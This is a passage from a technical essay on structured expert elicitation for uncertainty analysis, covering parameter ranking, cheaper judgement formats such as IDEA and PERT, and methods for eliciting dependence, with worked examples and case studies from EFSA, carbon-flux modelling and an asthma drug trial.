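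Some panels have worked much faster. The Department of Health panel produced three distributions in a day, though all three were for changes in the same illness rate in different age groups, so much of the evidence overlapped. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a one-day elicitation in March 2019 for a clinical trial in motor neurone disease. Three consultants judged five parameters and ten seed questions, which have known answers and are used to measure each expert's accuracy. Each consultant gave a median, two quartiles and two limits for every parameter and seed question, a total of 75 numbers.

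Experts can evidently produce many numbers in a day, but the number of answers doesn't show whether the last were as careful as the first. Researchers could test this by putting seed questions in random order and comparing early answers with late ones. EFSA's warning that experts tire after two or at most three days is practical advice, not an experimental result. Checking the experts can also take up most of the questions, as it did in the trial, where ten of the 15 were about things the organisers already knew.

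Planners should budget by the number of questions experts must answer rather than the number of parameters, because one parameter can require more than one question. In GSK's rare-disease trial, the experts had to judge two proportions so that the statisticians could calculate one hazard ratio.

### Share of variance and drops in importance

Analysts who have divided up the variance can stop adding parameters to the workshop list when those on it account for most of the variance. Adding up first-order indices is the wrong way to check this, because they leave out interactions. In the importer's model, the indices of all four parameters sum to only about 86%, so a team that had decided to stop at 90% would send all four to workshops and still miss its target.

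A better method is to calculate the average variance that would remain if the chosen parameters were known exactly. Workshops on p (the share of consignments that spoil) and c (the cost of each spoiled consignment) would leave only N (the number of consignments) and f (the fixed cost) with rough distributions, and these two account for 2.4% of the variance. This figure is a direct test of EFSA's argument that such parameters contribute only a small part of the uncertainty. EFSA does not say what percentage would be small enough.

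Analysts can also look for a sharp drop in the ranking. The one-way difference falls from 10 for c to 2 for N, so the obvious cutoff is between them. But the size of a drop depends on the measure. By one-way difference, c is five times as important as N, while by first-order index it is 25 times as important, because the index is based on variance, which squares differences. Some rankings decline smoothly and have no obvious cutoff.

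Many minor parameters can also matter as a group. Suppose a model adds up 40 independent parameters, four of which together account for 64% of the variance and the other 36 for 1% each. Doubling one minor parameter's margin would raise the standard deviation of the result by 1.5%. If the analysts had been equally overconfident about all 36, doubling all their margins would raise it by 44%. Analysts should therefore calculate the minor parameters' combined share of the variance.

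When a parameter matters to a decision, a workshop on it should also cost no more than learning the parameter is worth. If refrigeration costs €12,000 a year, learning p exactly is worth about €1,600 for one year's decision. Six experts charging €500 each for a day would cost €3,000 in fees alone, so the importer should not hold a workshop on p for that decision. A workshop could be worthwhile if the importer were choosing a refrigeration contract for several years.

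### Parameters that one panel can judge

EFSA notes that the same experts are rarely suitable for a large number of parameters. The six top-ranked parameters may therefore need three panels, while one panel could judge the first, second, fourth and seventh. If the budget covers only one panel, the analysts can compare the variance that would remain under each possible grouping. A lower-ranked parameter is sometimes worth including because a suitable panel is already meeting, but it should not displace a major parameter merely because the major one is inconvenient to elicit.

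In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan gives three options for handling many quantities. The first is EFSA's procedure of minimal assessment and ranking. Another is to hold a full workshop for some of the quantities and then send the same experts a questionnaire about others, since they have already learned how to make the judgements. The Department of Health experts received a questionnaire a few days after their workshop about how illness rates might change under different scenarios.

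His remaining option, which he calls elaboration, is to reduce the number of quantities by assuming how they are related. The response to a drug at every possible dose is an infinite number of quantities, but if the analysts assume a standard S-shaped curve, the experts need to judge only its two constants. The Department of Health project needed the change in illness rates at every age. Its panel judged three groups (under 18, 40 to 65, and over 85), and the analysts drew a smooth curve through the results for the ages in between. Elaboration saves a great deal of expert time, but an error in the assumed curve affects every quantity calculated from it, and a sensitivity analysis of the curve's constants will not reveal that error.

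### Advice for health care

*Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021), by a team led from the University of York, recommends asking about quantities that could be observed, choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject, and eliciting each expert's beliefs individually. A parameter that cannot be observed, such as an odds ratio, may therefore need several questions about quantities that can, such as proportions of patients. This reduces the number of parameters a panel can cover.

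The York advice is less helpful for deciding how many parameters should get a workshop. Bojke and colleagues found that existing guidelines offered almost no empirical evidence for their recommendations. Two guidelines in the *Review of SEE guidelines* recommend defining criteria for selecting quantities, such as probabilities, consequences and constraints. In practice, the choice depends largely on how many experts are available and for how long.

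Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, found that most appraisals by NICE, which decides what treatments the English health service should fund, had not used structured elicitation, so the question of how many parameters get a workshop did not arise. They advise against merely asking clinicians for a best estimate or for approval of a survival curve the analysts have already chosen. They also discuss a way to ask fewer questions, in which experts judge the share of patients still alive at a single future time and analysts use the answer to choose between survival curves.

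### When a rough figure does little harm

The consignment model shows why rough estimates are tolerable for low-ranked parameters. Suppose the analysts send p and c to a workshop and keep their own figures for N and f. The table shows the effect of one error at a time, with the other figures kept at their original values.

| Mistake | Mean cost (€ thousand) | Standard deviation (€ thousand) | Change in standard deviation |
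|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8.47 | – |
| Margin for f should be 0.4, not 0.2 | 11 | 8.48 | +0.1% |
| Margin for N should be 20, not 10 | 11 | 8.77 | +3.5% |
| Margin for c should be 2, not 1 | 11 | 13.22 | +56% |
| Margin for p should be 0.06, not 0.03 | 11 | 14.43 | +70% |
| Best estimate of N should be 130, not 100 | 14 | 10.96 | +29% |

If an analyst is twice as confident about N or f as the evidence justifies, the result barely changes. A day of expert time on N's marginal distribution could correct the result's standard deviation by a few per cent at most, which nobody using the result would notice.

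### When the best estimate is wrong

The last row of the table shows a different kind of mistake. Perhaps the analysts used last year's number of consignments and did not know about a large new contract. The mean cost rises from €11,000 to €14,000, although N was near the bottom of the ranking.

The ranking did not reveal the problem because it was based on the stated margin. A value of 130 is three margins above the best estimate, and the analysts' normal distribution gives only about a 0.1% chance of a higher value. The model multiplies N, p and c, so a 30% error in the best estimate of any one of them changes the mean cost by €3,000. For p, however, a 30% error is 0.015, only half the stated margin, so the simulation already allows for it.

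This error would also change the importer's decision about refrigeration at €12,000 a year. With 130 consignments, the expected spoilage is €13,000, so the importer should buy refrigeration. In the analysis of decisions, learning N had almost no value at this price because the analysis relied on the same margin.

N would have stayed below the cutoff even with a realistic margin of 30. Its one-way difference would have been 6, well below the 10 for c. But its first-order index would have risen from 1.4% to about 10.5%, which might have prompted somebody to check the figure.

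EFSA's defence of minimal assessment therefore holds when margins are somewhat too narrow, but it fails when a best estimate is badly wrong. This gap is serious because nobody outside the working group sees the parameters near the bottom of the list.

### Testing the line and ranking again

Analysts can widen suspect margins before they rank the parameters. They should widen one margin at a time and see whether that parameter crosses the line. Multiplying every margin by the same factor wouldn't change the order in the importer's model, because all the one-way differences would grow in proportion. The margin for N would have to grow fivefold, to 50, before N matched c. A margin of 1.2 instead of 1 would bring c level with p, but this wouldn't change which parameters get a workshop if both were already getting one.

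The analysts can test the best estimates by varying each one by a fixed percentage, such as 30%, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Raising N reverses the decision about refrigeration, so N needs a check, though not a workshop. Varying f changes the cost by €300 and cannot affect the decision.

An outside expert can make that check quickly. The analysts could show the expert each low-ranked parameter's definition, best estimate and margin, and ask what could put the true value well outside the range. For N, a call to the sales department would probably be enough. If there is time, the expert should give a figure from the definition alone before seeing the analysts' estimate, which would anchor the expert's judgement.

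Ranking again after the first workshops is useful even if the analysts' margins were sound. If the panel decides that p is more likely to be around 0.10 than 0.05, and keeps the margin at 0.03, the importance of the other parameters changes too:

| Parameter | One-way difference before the workshop | One-way difference after |
|---|---|---|
| p | 12 | 12 |
| c | 10 | 20 |
| N | 2 | 4 |
| f | 0.4 | 0.4 |

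Both c and N now matter twice as much because more of the consignments spoil, even though nobody has learned anything new about either. If the workshop on c was still to come, c is now the most important parameter in the model.

In a 2016 draft of its guidance on uncertainty, EFSA recommends this iterative approach, with sensitivity analysis used to decide where further refinement would contribute most. This is awkward to combine with EFSA's advice to settle the whole programme before inviting the experts. One compromise is to leave the last half-day of a two-day workshop unassigned, prepare dossiers for two or three candidate parameters, and rerun the ranking overnight.

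### The carbon balance of England and Wales

Kennedy, O'Hagan and colleagues (2008) used a similar procedure in *Quantifying uncertainty in the biospheric carbon flux for England and Wales* to estimate how much carbon the vegetation and soils of the two countries absorbed in 2000. They worked with a computer model that simulates plant growth, decay and soil processes. It divides the vegetation into grassland, crops, deciduous broadleaf trees and evergreen needleleaf trees. Each type has 25 parameters, making 100 in all, and the model also needs data on soil, climate and land cover.

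Ian Woodward, the plant scientist who originated the model, began by giving a rough range for each input. The team then ranked the inputs separately for each vegetation type. Running the model thousands of times for each of 707 map squares was impractical, so the team chose 33 sites and built 132 emulators, one for each vegetation type at each site. Each emulator needed 200 or 300 runs of the model.

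Twelve plant parameters were influential: five for crops, three for grassland, three for evergreens and one for deciduous trees. The team questioned Woodward again about these in more detail. The remaining plant parameters kept normal distributions, with the rough range treated as two standard deviations either side of the mean. Three soil properties also mattered for every plant type, but the team had detailed soil data, so it did not need to elicit them.

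One expert, who had created the model, made all the plant judgements, so this was not a SHELF workshop. Most of the second-round answers were also ranges that the team converted into normal distributions. The main gain was a clearer question, about the average for all the plants in a map square rather than for a single species. The team gave special treatment to one parameter, the lifespan of evergreen leaves. These leaves can live for several years but usually die in autumn, so the team used a distribution with five peaks.

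With every input fixed at its mean, the model's estimate of the carbon absorbed was 9.06 million tonnes. When the inputs were treated as uncertain, the mean estimate was 7.61 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.61 million. The estimate fell by 16% because the model, like the one in the mosquito example, is nonlinear. This comparison cannot show how much the second round of questions helped, because it compares fixed inputs with uncertain ones, not rough judgements with careful ones.

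Grassland accounted for 87% of the variance in the national total, crops for 10% and the two kinds of tree together for less than 3%. Yet four of the 12 carefully judged parameters concerned trees, because the team ranked parameters within each vegetation type rather than by their effect on the national total. The parameter that took the most work was evergreen leaf lifespan, although evergreens contributed only 0.2% of the variance. Ranking within types made some sense because the team also wanted maps for each type, but for the total alone, more of Woodward's time should have gone to grassland. Kennedy and colleagues recommended that later work concentrate on the grassland parameters.

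They also warned that the ranking could change, because they had treated the land-cover map as exact and expected the trees' share of the variance to rise substantially if they allowed for errors in it. O'Hagan (2012) returned to the case in *Probabilistic uncertainty specification* and included land cover among the uncertain inputs.

The sensitivity analysis also exposed a fault in the model. Its simulated plants died in dense soil, even at densities that occur in reality. More careful judgements about the plants would not have corrected this, and the team concluded that the modellers had to improve how the model represented soil.

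## Judgement formats between the rough estimate and the workshop

Some parameters matter too much for a minimal assessment but not enough to justify a workshop, and others would justify one but there is no money left for it. Analysts can use several cheaper methods to elicit expert judgements about these parameters. The quickest takes one expert a few minutes and produces only a range. The most demanding involves ten or more experts and can take weeks, though nobody has to travel.

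### Intervals and probability bounds

In the simplest format, experts give the lowest and highest values a parameter could have. Analysts then use interval analysis to calculate the lowest and highest results the model can produce from values inside those ranges. Suppose the importer's advisers know only that the share of spoiled consignments, p, lies between 0.02 and 0.08. In the minimal assessment, these figures lay one margin of error either side of the best estimate, but here they are firm limits. The expected cost is 200p + 1 in thousands of euros, so it lies between €5,000 and €17,000. Nobody has claimed that values in the middle of the range are more probable than those at the ends, or that all of them are equally probable.

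A range is often enough for a screening question. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* gives an example about children who eat chocolate made with milk powder contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical. For one-year-olds, interval analysis puts the worst-case daily exposure between 5.5 and 33.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Even the low end is 11 times the tolerable intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

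The drawback is that ranges widen quickly as analysts add parameters, because each end combines the most extreme values of all the parameters. When EFSA gave the same worst-case inputs illustrative distributions and ran a simulation, 95% of the results fell between 7.7 and 14.8 milligrams. This narrower range depends on the distributions EFSA chose and on treating the inputs as independent.

Experts also find it hard to give firm limits, because a range that covers every possibility may be too wide to use. Narrowing it to "realistic" values helps only if someone states how probable those values are. A probability bound does this by giving a threshold and an upper limit on the probability that the parameter exceeds it.

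Suppose the importer's experts give at most a 5% probability to each of four events: more than 120 consignments a year, a spoiled share above 0.12, a cost above €4,000 per spoiled consignment, and a fixed cost above €1,400. If none of these happens, the yearly cost is at most 120 × 0.12 × €4,000 + €1,400 = €59,000. The cost can be higher only if at least one of the four happens, which has a probability of at most 5% + 5% + 5% + 5% = 20%.

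This calculation, called probability bounds analysis, needs no distributions and holds even if the parameters depend on one another, but its answer may be very loose. Under the distributions that the analysts chose in their minimal assessments, the probability of a cost above €59,000 is well under 1%. EFSA allows analysts to try other thresholds to get a more useful answer, provided that each bound is a genuine judgement and none contradicts another. The method is suitable when a model's users care about one safety limit and experts can say little about the parameters beyond a value that each is unlikely to exceed.

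### Three-point estimates

Adding a most likely value between the lowest and highest gives a three-point estimate. Analysts usually turn it into a distribution in one of two ways. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line from the lowest value, L, to a peak at the most likely value, M, and falls in a straight line to the highest value, U. A PERT distribution, named after a project-planning technique, is a beta distribution stretched to run from L to U, with a smooth peak at M. Their means and standard deviations are:

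- Triangular: mean (L + M + U) / 3, standard deviation √[(L² + M² + U² − LM − LU − MU) / 18]
- PERT: mean (L + 4M + U) / 6, standard deviation conventionally (U − L) / 6

Suppose a shipper tells the importer that a spoiled consignment costs at least €1,000, most likely €2,000 and at most €6,000.

| | Triangular | PERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (€ thousand) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation (€ thousand) | 1.08 | 0.83 |
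| Probability of a cost above €4,000 | 20% | 6% |
| Expected yearly cost in the model (€ thousand) | 16 | 13.5 |

The PERT figure of 0.83 comes from a rule of thumb; the exact standard deviation of this curve is 0.87. The difference between the columns matters more, because it can change the decision. If refrigeration cost €14,000 a year, buying it would be worthwhile under the triangular distribution, which gives an expected spoilage of €15,000, but not under the PERT distribution, which gives €12,500. The shipper's three numbers are the same in both cases, so the analyst's choice of formula determines whether the shipper should buy.

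EFSA's melamine simulation uses triangular distributions for a child's lowest body weight and highest chocolate consumption, and a PERT distribution for the highest melamine concentration. EFSA preferred PERT for the concentration because it can fall away more quickly near the upper end, where the powder would contain no milk. EFSA also gave the most likely value much more weight than the usual 4 in the formula, which made the distribution about half as wide as a standard PERT with the same peak. An analyst who reports only "a PERT distribution" and three numbers may therefore leave out an important choice, the weight on the most likely value.

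Both forms also treat values outside the limits as impossible, so they suit parameters with real physical or contractual limits. They can represent a lopsided parameter, such as the cost of a spoiled consignment, better than a single margin of error can. To make the hidden judgement visible, the analyst can ask the shipper whether the chance of a cost above €4,000 is closer to one in five or one in sixteen. For an important parameter, asking for a median and quartiles would take only a little longer, and the result would depend less on the formula.

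### Semi-formal elicitation

A semi-formal elicitation produces a full distribution with some of SHELF's safeguards, but it usually takes place within a working group that already exists. EFSA keeps these requirements:

- The question is unambiguous, and its answer could in principle be measured.
- The group has the right expertise and basic training in probability, and receives the evidence in time to read it.
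- Members give ranges before medians or quartiles, and judge privately before they judge as a group.
- A neutral facilitator runs the session and does not contribute judgements on that question.
- The record includes the method, the result and the reasons for it.

Semi-formal elicitation takes less work than formal elicitation mainly because it doesn't require recruiting a new panel. In a formal elicitation at EFSA, the working group defines the problem, a steering group chooses the experts and the method, and an elicitation group collects the judgements. Each stage ends in an internal review. The semi-formal version omits the steering group and these reviews, so nobody outside the working group checks the question or the choice of experts before the experts make their judgements. EFSA accepts that this leaves more room for bias. If the working group's members share a blind spot, following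 the procedure correctly probably won't remove it.

In *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)*, Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) describe three situations that can justify the shorter form: urgent assessments, less important parameters, and judgements about the overall uncertainty of a conclusion.

In EFSA's invented example, a sensitivity analysis shows that the maximum proportion of milk powder in chocolate has little influence on the result, so the working group judges it during a meeting. The members first answer privately using quartiles, then discuss their answers and agree on limits of 20% and 30%, a median of 27.5% and quartiles of 27% and 28%. The software fits a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between 26.3% and 28.8%.

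Under that curve, the probability of a value below 25% is only about 0.03%, although the group had set its lower plausible limit at 20%. A facilitator should have asked whether the limit was too cautious or the quartiles were too close together.

EFSA also allows groups to give approximate probabilities, which are ranges such as 66–90%. Its standard scale has nine ranges, from "almost impossible" (0–1%) through "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). EFSA adapted the scale from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts can select several neighbouring ranges if a single range would overstate what they know, and selecting all nine means they can't reach a conclusion. EFSA prefers experts to state their own probability or range if they can.

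If the importer's group judges that p is 66–90% likely to be below 0.08, the probability that p is higher is at most 34%. The analysts can use that figure in a probability bounds analysis, but if all four parameters have the same 34% bound, the total is 136%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Ranges this wide are more useful for a single yes-or-no question, or for the conclusion of an assessment, than for several inputs to one model.

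Sahlin and colleagues found that expressing judgements this way was common in EFSA's assessments, even though none of its three formal protocols was designed for it. They warn that a range can have several meanings. For example, 66–90% could represent one person's imprecise belief or the different beliefs of several people. They also worry that the verbal labels influence experts who are supposed to judge by the numbers alone. They regard using approximate probabilities to answer yes-or-no questions as a new elicitation method, and recommend that EFSA describe and justify it better.

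### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Researchers developed the protocol in response to Australian government requests for better judgements about biosecurity. Its usual format consists of four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

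The experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, do this by stretching each side of the range in proportion. If L, B and U are the expert's lowest, best and highest values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common level, then

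new lower value = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper value = B + (U − B) × S/C

An expert who gives a lowest value of 8, a highest value of 14 and a best estimate of 10, and is 60% confident in that range, gets a rescaled range of about 7.3 to 15.3 at the 80% level. The best estimate stays at 10. If a rescaled value is impossible, such as a negative number of animals, the analyst cuts the range off at the nearest possible value.

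Proportional stretching is only a convenience. In a normal distribution, an 80% range is about 1.52 times as wide as a 60% range, but the formula makes it 1.33 times as wide. Hemming and colleagues use the rescaled ranges mainly to help experts compare their answers, and ask them to correct any range that no longer matches what they believe. Despite the rescaling, they keep the confidence question because an earlier experiment found that asking it reduced overconfidence.

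The experts answer privately in the first round. They then see everyone's answers under code names, discuss why the answers differ without trying to reach agreement, and answer privately again. The result is usually the second-round averages of the lower values, the best estimates and the upper values.

Discussion can help experts correct mistakes that would go unnoticed in an average. In one group estimating the density of starfish on a coral reef, a single very high answer raised the average best estimate to 10.16 per survey tow, although all the other best estimates were 0.5 or lower. After discussion, three members revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32.

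Averaging the values also produces odd results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert's 80% range is 2 to 4 and another's is 8 to 10. The average is 5 to 7, which lies outside both ranges and is no wider than either. Linear pooling instead fits a distribution to each expert's answers and averages the probabilities. If both experts' beliefs follow normal curves, the pooled distribution has two peaks and an 80% range of about 2.3 to 9.7. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, consider averaging the values reasonable because it is simple, but acknowledge that linear pooling may perform better.

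Linear pooling needs a distribution from each expert, and the answers to the four questions do not define one. The best estimate could be a mean, a median or the most likely value, and the probability outside the range could be divided between the two sides in any proportion. An analyst who wants to run a simulation has to settle both points, preferably by telling the experts beforehand how their answers will be interpreted.

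IDEA's main practical advantage is that every stage can take place remotely. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-week exercise about the Great Barrier Reef, run using one teleconference, email and PDF forms. Seventy-six people completed the first round in two weeks and were divided into eight groups. Each group sent comments to a facilitator, who circulated them daily for ten days, and the second round took less than a week. Eighteen people withdrew between the rounds, so the team recommends recruiting 10 to 12 people for a group that needs five to nine.

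A remote exercise can also cover a long list of quantities. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts attended a one-hour online meeting and then received a spreadsheet by email, in which they estimated how well different groups of species survive under nine kinds of land use. Plant experts had 33 groups to assess, so each could make up to 297 estimates, although experts could skip any they did not know about. A SHELF workshop could not cover so many quantities, but a facilitator also cannot question an expert closely about that many answers.

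Jiang and colleagues prefer live video sessions because they have found that experts engage well and can fit the sessions around clinical work more easily. In their experience, 15 minutes is enough to discuss two quantities. They recommend 10 to 20 experts, split between several sessions if necessary. For trials in rare diseases, where experts live far apart, they favour IDEA over SHELF because they say SHELF needs a face-to-face meeting. This is not strictly true, since the elbow surgeons held their SHELF workshop on Zoom. A stronger reason for choosing IDEA is that scattered experts do not have to stay in one meeting until they agree on a distribution.

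IDEA saves less for a single parameter. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. But they consider 15 to 20 questions manageable in one day face to face, whereas EFSA expects a good SHELF group to cover four to six parameters in two days. IDEA therefore suits a batch of middle-ranked parameters that the same people can judge, especially when an estimate and a range are enough.

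### Carrying ranges and distributions through one model

A finished model may contain a workshop distribution for one parameter, rough distributions for some and only a range for another. It is better to keep the range separate and run the simulation at different values within it than to turn it into a uniform distribution, which would add a claim the expert never made.

The importer's cost always rises with p, so if p is known only to lie between 0.02 and 0.08, two simulations are enough, one with p fixed at 0.02 and the other with p fixed at 0.08. In both, the other three parameters vary according to their distributions. The last row of the table shows the result if p instead has the beta distribution from the minimal assessment.

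| Value of p | Mean cost (€ thousand) | Standard deviation (€ thousand) | Probability of a cost above €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 2.1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.08 | 17 | 8.2 | 30% |
| Beta distribution | 11 | 8.5 | 12% |

The analysts would report that the probability of a cost above €20,000 is between almost 0 and 30%. This range is less satisfying than a single figure of 12%, but it separates the uncertainty they can describe with probabilities from the uncertainty they cannot. If the result rose and then fell as p increased, they would also have to run simulations at values of p between the two ends of its range.

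Probability bounds are harder in practice to combine with distributions, so EFSA advises against attempting the full calculation. Analysts can instead derive a bound from each distribution and add the probabilities of exceeding the bounds, as before. In the importer's model, three quantities each have a 5% probability of exceeding their bounds, which are about 116 for the number of consignments, about €3,900 for the cost of each spoiled one, and about €1,300 for the fixed cost. With p at no more than 0.08, the total cost therefore has at most a 15% probability of exceeding about €37,500.

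Analysts can get a tighter answer by first simulating together the three other parameters, which have full distributions. With p set at 0.08, the cost then has about a 5% probability of exceeding €32,000. This answer assumes those three parameters are independent, whereas the looser one does not.

### The case for refusing a precise number

Some analysts think a range is the honest answer when people know very little. Lohn (2026) makes this argument about the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In one study, sceptics put the probability of such a catastrophe at 0.001 and concerned forecasters put it at 0.25. Lohn suspects that part of the disagreement comes from asking for a single probability when people have very little evidence.

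Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die when somebody has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side is certain to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star with a strength of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. Somebody asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that figure doesn't show how much is unknown.

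Lohn therefore suggests recording three numbers that add up to 1: the certainty that an event will happen, the certainty that it will not, and the remaining ignorance. A forecast of 0.25 could come from an expert with no ignorance (0.25, 0.75 and 0) or from one with almost no evidence (0.001, 0.003 and 0.996). In both cases the evidence against the event is three times as strong as the evidence for it, but a government might respond to the two experts very differently.

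A more general theory of imprecise probability uses prices to define the gap between lower and upper probabilities. An expert might pay up to €0.20 for a contract that pays €1 if an event happens, but refuse to sell it for less than €0.50. The expert's lower probability is then 0.2 and the upper probability is 0.5, whereas giving a single price for both buying and selling would mean claiming to know more about the event.

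The reply is that a decision still needs some weighting of the possibilities. Suppose refrigeration costs €12,000 a year and the importer knows only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.08. The expected spoilage is then between €4,000 and €16,000, so the range alone does not show whether to buy. An importer who prepares for the worst would buy refrigeration, in effect treating p as 0.08. One who wants to limit the largest possible mistake would decline, because buying could waste €8,000 and declining only €4,000. One who averages over the two ends of the range would buy if 0.08 gets more than two-thirds of the weight. The importer has to choose one of these approaches, and the range is no basis for preferring any of them.

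EFSA prefers probability because decision-makers need to know what the possible answers are and how likely each one is. Probability can also represent the ignorance in Lohn's example. An observer could assign probabilities to the number of stars on the three hidden sides. The chance of throwing a star would then have a distribution from 1/6 to 4/6, and its width would show how much there was to learn. Lohn could fairly object that these probabilities are as poorly supported as the original 1/3.

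For most model parameters, analysts can postpone the dispute. If refrigeration costs €20,000 or €3,000 a year, they can decide whether to buy it from the range for p alone. At €12,000, the choice depends on whether the expected value of p is above 0.06, which an expert can judge more easily than a whole distribution.

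## Parameters that depend on one another

Analysts can give every parameter a sound distribution and still get the wrong uncertainty in the result if they overlook dependence between parameters. Two parameters are dependent if learning the value of one would change what the experts believe about the other. A simulation that draws each parameter separately ignores dependence, as did the variance shares used to rank the importer's parameters.

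Suppose a model adds two parameters with standard deviations of 3 and 4. If they are independent, a high value of one often meets a low value of the other, and the sum has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. More generally, it is

√(3² + 4² + 2 × r × 3 × 4)

where r is the correlation, which runs from −1 (the two always move in opposite directions) through 0 to 1 (they always move together). With a correlation of 0.59, the standard deviation is about 6.25. With −0.59 it is only 3.3.

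When a model multiplies parameters, dependence between them also changes the average result. Delays at a port could raise both the share of the importer's consignments that spoil, p, and the cost of each spoiled one, c. If p and c had a correlation of about that size, the expected cost of spoilage would rise from €10,000 to about €11,700. Refrigeration at €11,000 a year would then be worth buying, but an importer who treated p and c as independent would decline it.

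Five parameters form 10 pairs that could be linked, and ten parameters form 45. Data often can't show how the parameters in a pair are linked because, as *Eliciting multivariate uncertainty from experts* points out, analysts may have data on each quantity but none on how they are related. Many links hardly matter, though. For example, a correlation of 0.59 between the importer's number of consignments and fixed cost would add only about 0.2 to a variance of 72. Analysts can try a plausible correlation in the simulation for each pair they suspect is linked, and ask the experts only about the pairs that change the result.

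### Asking for independent parts

The simplest remedy is to restructure the question. *Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to the SHELF software, uses the example of a clinical trial at two centres. An expert's median estimate of the patient dropout rate is 15% at the first centre and 20% at the second. If the first rate turned out to be high, the expert would expect the second to be high too.

The expert could instead judge the first rate and the difference between the two, which avoids having to judge a correlation. If these have standard deviations of 6 and 4.5 percentage points, and the expert considers them independent, the second rate has a standard deviation of √(36 + 20.25) = 7.5 points and a correlation of 6 / 7.5 = 0.8 with the first. GSK did much the same when it asked its experts for a proportion on placebo and then for the difference the drug would make.

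Restructuring works only if the experts judge the new quantities to be independent. The facilitator can check by asking them whether learning the first rate would change their view of the difference between the two rates. If a high first rate would make them expect a larger difference, the ratio of the rates may be a better choice.

### The extension method

Sometimes one parameter naturally comes before another, in time or as a cause. SHELF's extension method, new in version 4, uses that order. According to O'Hagan's *Welcome to SHELF v4* (2019), the method can produce a joint distribution or help experts judge a single quantity that they find easier to assess when they suppose another is known.

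Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, set out the steps for a first parameter Y and a second parameter X:

1. The analysts obtain a distribution for Y, from experts or from data.
2. The experts suppose that Y equals its median and judge a full distribution for X, with private judgements, discussion and the rational impartial observer as usual.
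3. They then judge only the median of X for several other values of Y, typically its 5th and 95th percentiles and then its quartiles.
4. The analysts fit a line or curve through these medians and move the distribution from step 2 along it, widening or narrowing it if the experts think that is right.

The experts therefore give one full conditional distribution and four medians instead of five full distributions. To simulate X and Y together, the computer draws a value of Y and then draws a value of X from the distribution for that value of Y.

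### The concordance method

Experts find conditional questions harder when the parameters have no natural order. They can instead judge each parameter separately, then judge the concordance probability, q, which is the probability that both true values lie on the same side of their respective medians. If the parameters are independent, q is 0.5, because both values will fall on the same side half the time.

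The analysts then join the two distributions with a normal copula, which combines them into a joint distribution without changing either one. The computer draws two normally distributed numbers with correlation r, finds the percentile of each, and takes the value at that percentile from the corresponding parameter's distribution. In the two-centre trial, a draw at the 75th percentile for the first centre becomes a drop-out rate of 20%, the expert's upper quartile for that centre.

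For two normal curves, the probability of landing on the same side of the medians is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Turning this round gives the correlation:

r = sin(π × (q − 0.5))

| Concordance probability q | Correlation r | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.59 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.0 |

The last column is for the sum of the parameters with standard deviations of 3 and 4. A rough estimate of q is good enough. If the experts say 0.7 when 0.6 or 0.8 would be right, the standard deviation of the sum is wrong by less than 10%, whereas assuming independence when q is 0.7 makes it 20% too small.

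With three parameters, the answers can contradict one another. The software guide gives an example with concordance probabilities of 0.8 for the first and second parameters, 0.7 for the first and third, and 0.1 for the second and third. The first two probabilities suggest that the second and third parameters tend to be high together, but the last implies a 90% chance that they fall on opposite sides of their medians. The software rejects this combination and reports that the last probability would have to lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The guide advises against using the method for more than three parameters.

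A normal copula also weakens the link between parameters at the extremes. With q at 0.7, if one parameter is above its median, the other has a 70% chance of being above its own median. But if one is above its 99th percentile, the other has less than a 20% chance of being above its own 99th percentile. A normal copula therefore poorly describes two parameters that a single disaster would push up together. Experts who have such a disaster in mind should judge its probability separately.

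### An asthma drug

Holzhauer and colleagues used both methods at the drug company Novartis in July 2019, when two large trials of the asthma drug fevipiprant were nearly complete. To succeed, the drug had to reduce asthma attacks by at least 40% and improve lung function, measured as the air a patient can breathe out in one second, by at least 120 millilitres. The earlier, smaller trials had not measured the effect on attacks, but one had measured a related effect, the reduction in a type of white blood cell in patients' phlegm.

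Five company experts, three of them from outside the drug's project team, met for four hours. Data from the earlier trial already gave a distribution for the reduction in cells, with a median of 66%. The dossier also summarised 22 trials of other treatments to show how this reduction related to attacks. The group first assumed that fevipiprant reduced the cells by 65%, a round number near the median. They gave a probability of 0.3 to attacks falling by less than 25%, 0.5 to less than 35% and 0.3 to more than 40%. The curve fitted to these probabilities had a median of 33.4%. The experts then judged the median reduction in attacks for cell reductions of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, in that order, and a simulation combined their answers with the distribution from the trial data.

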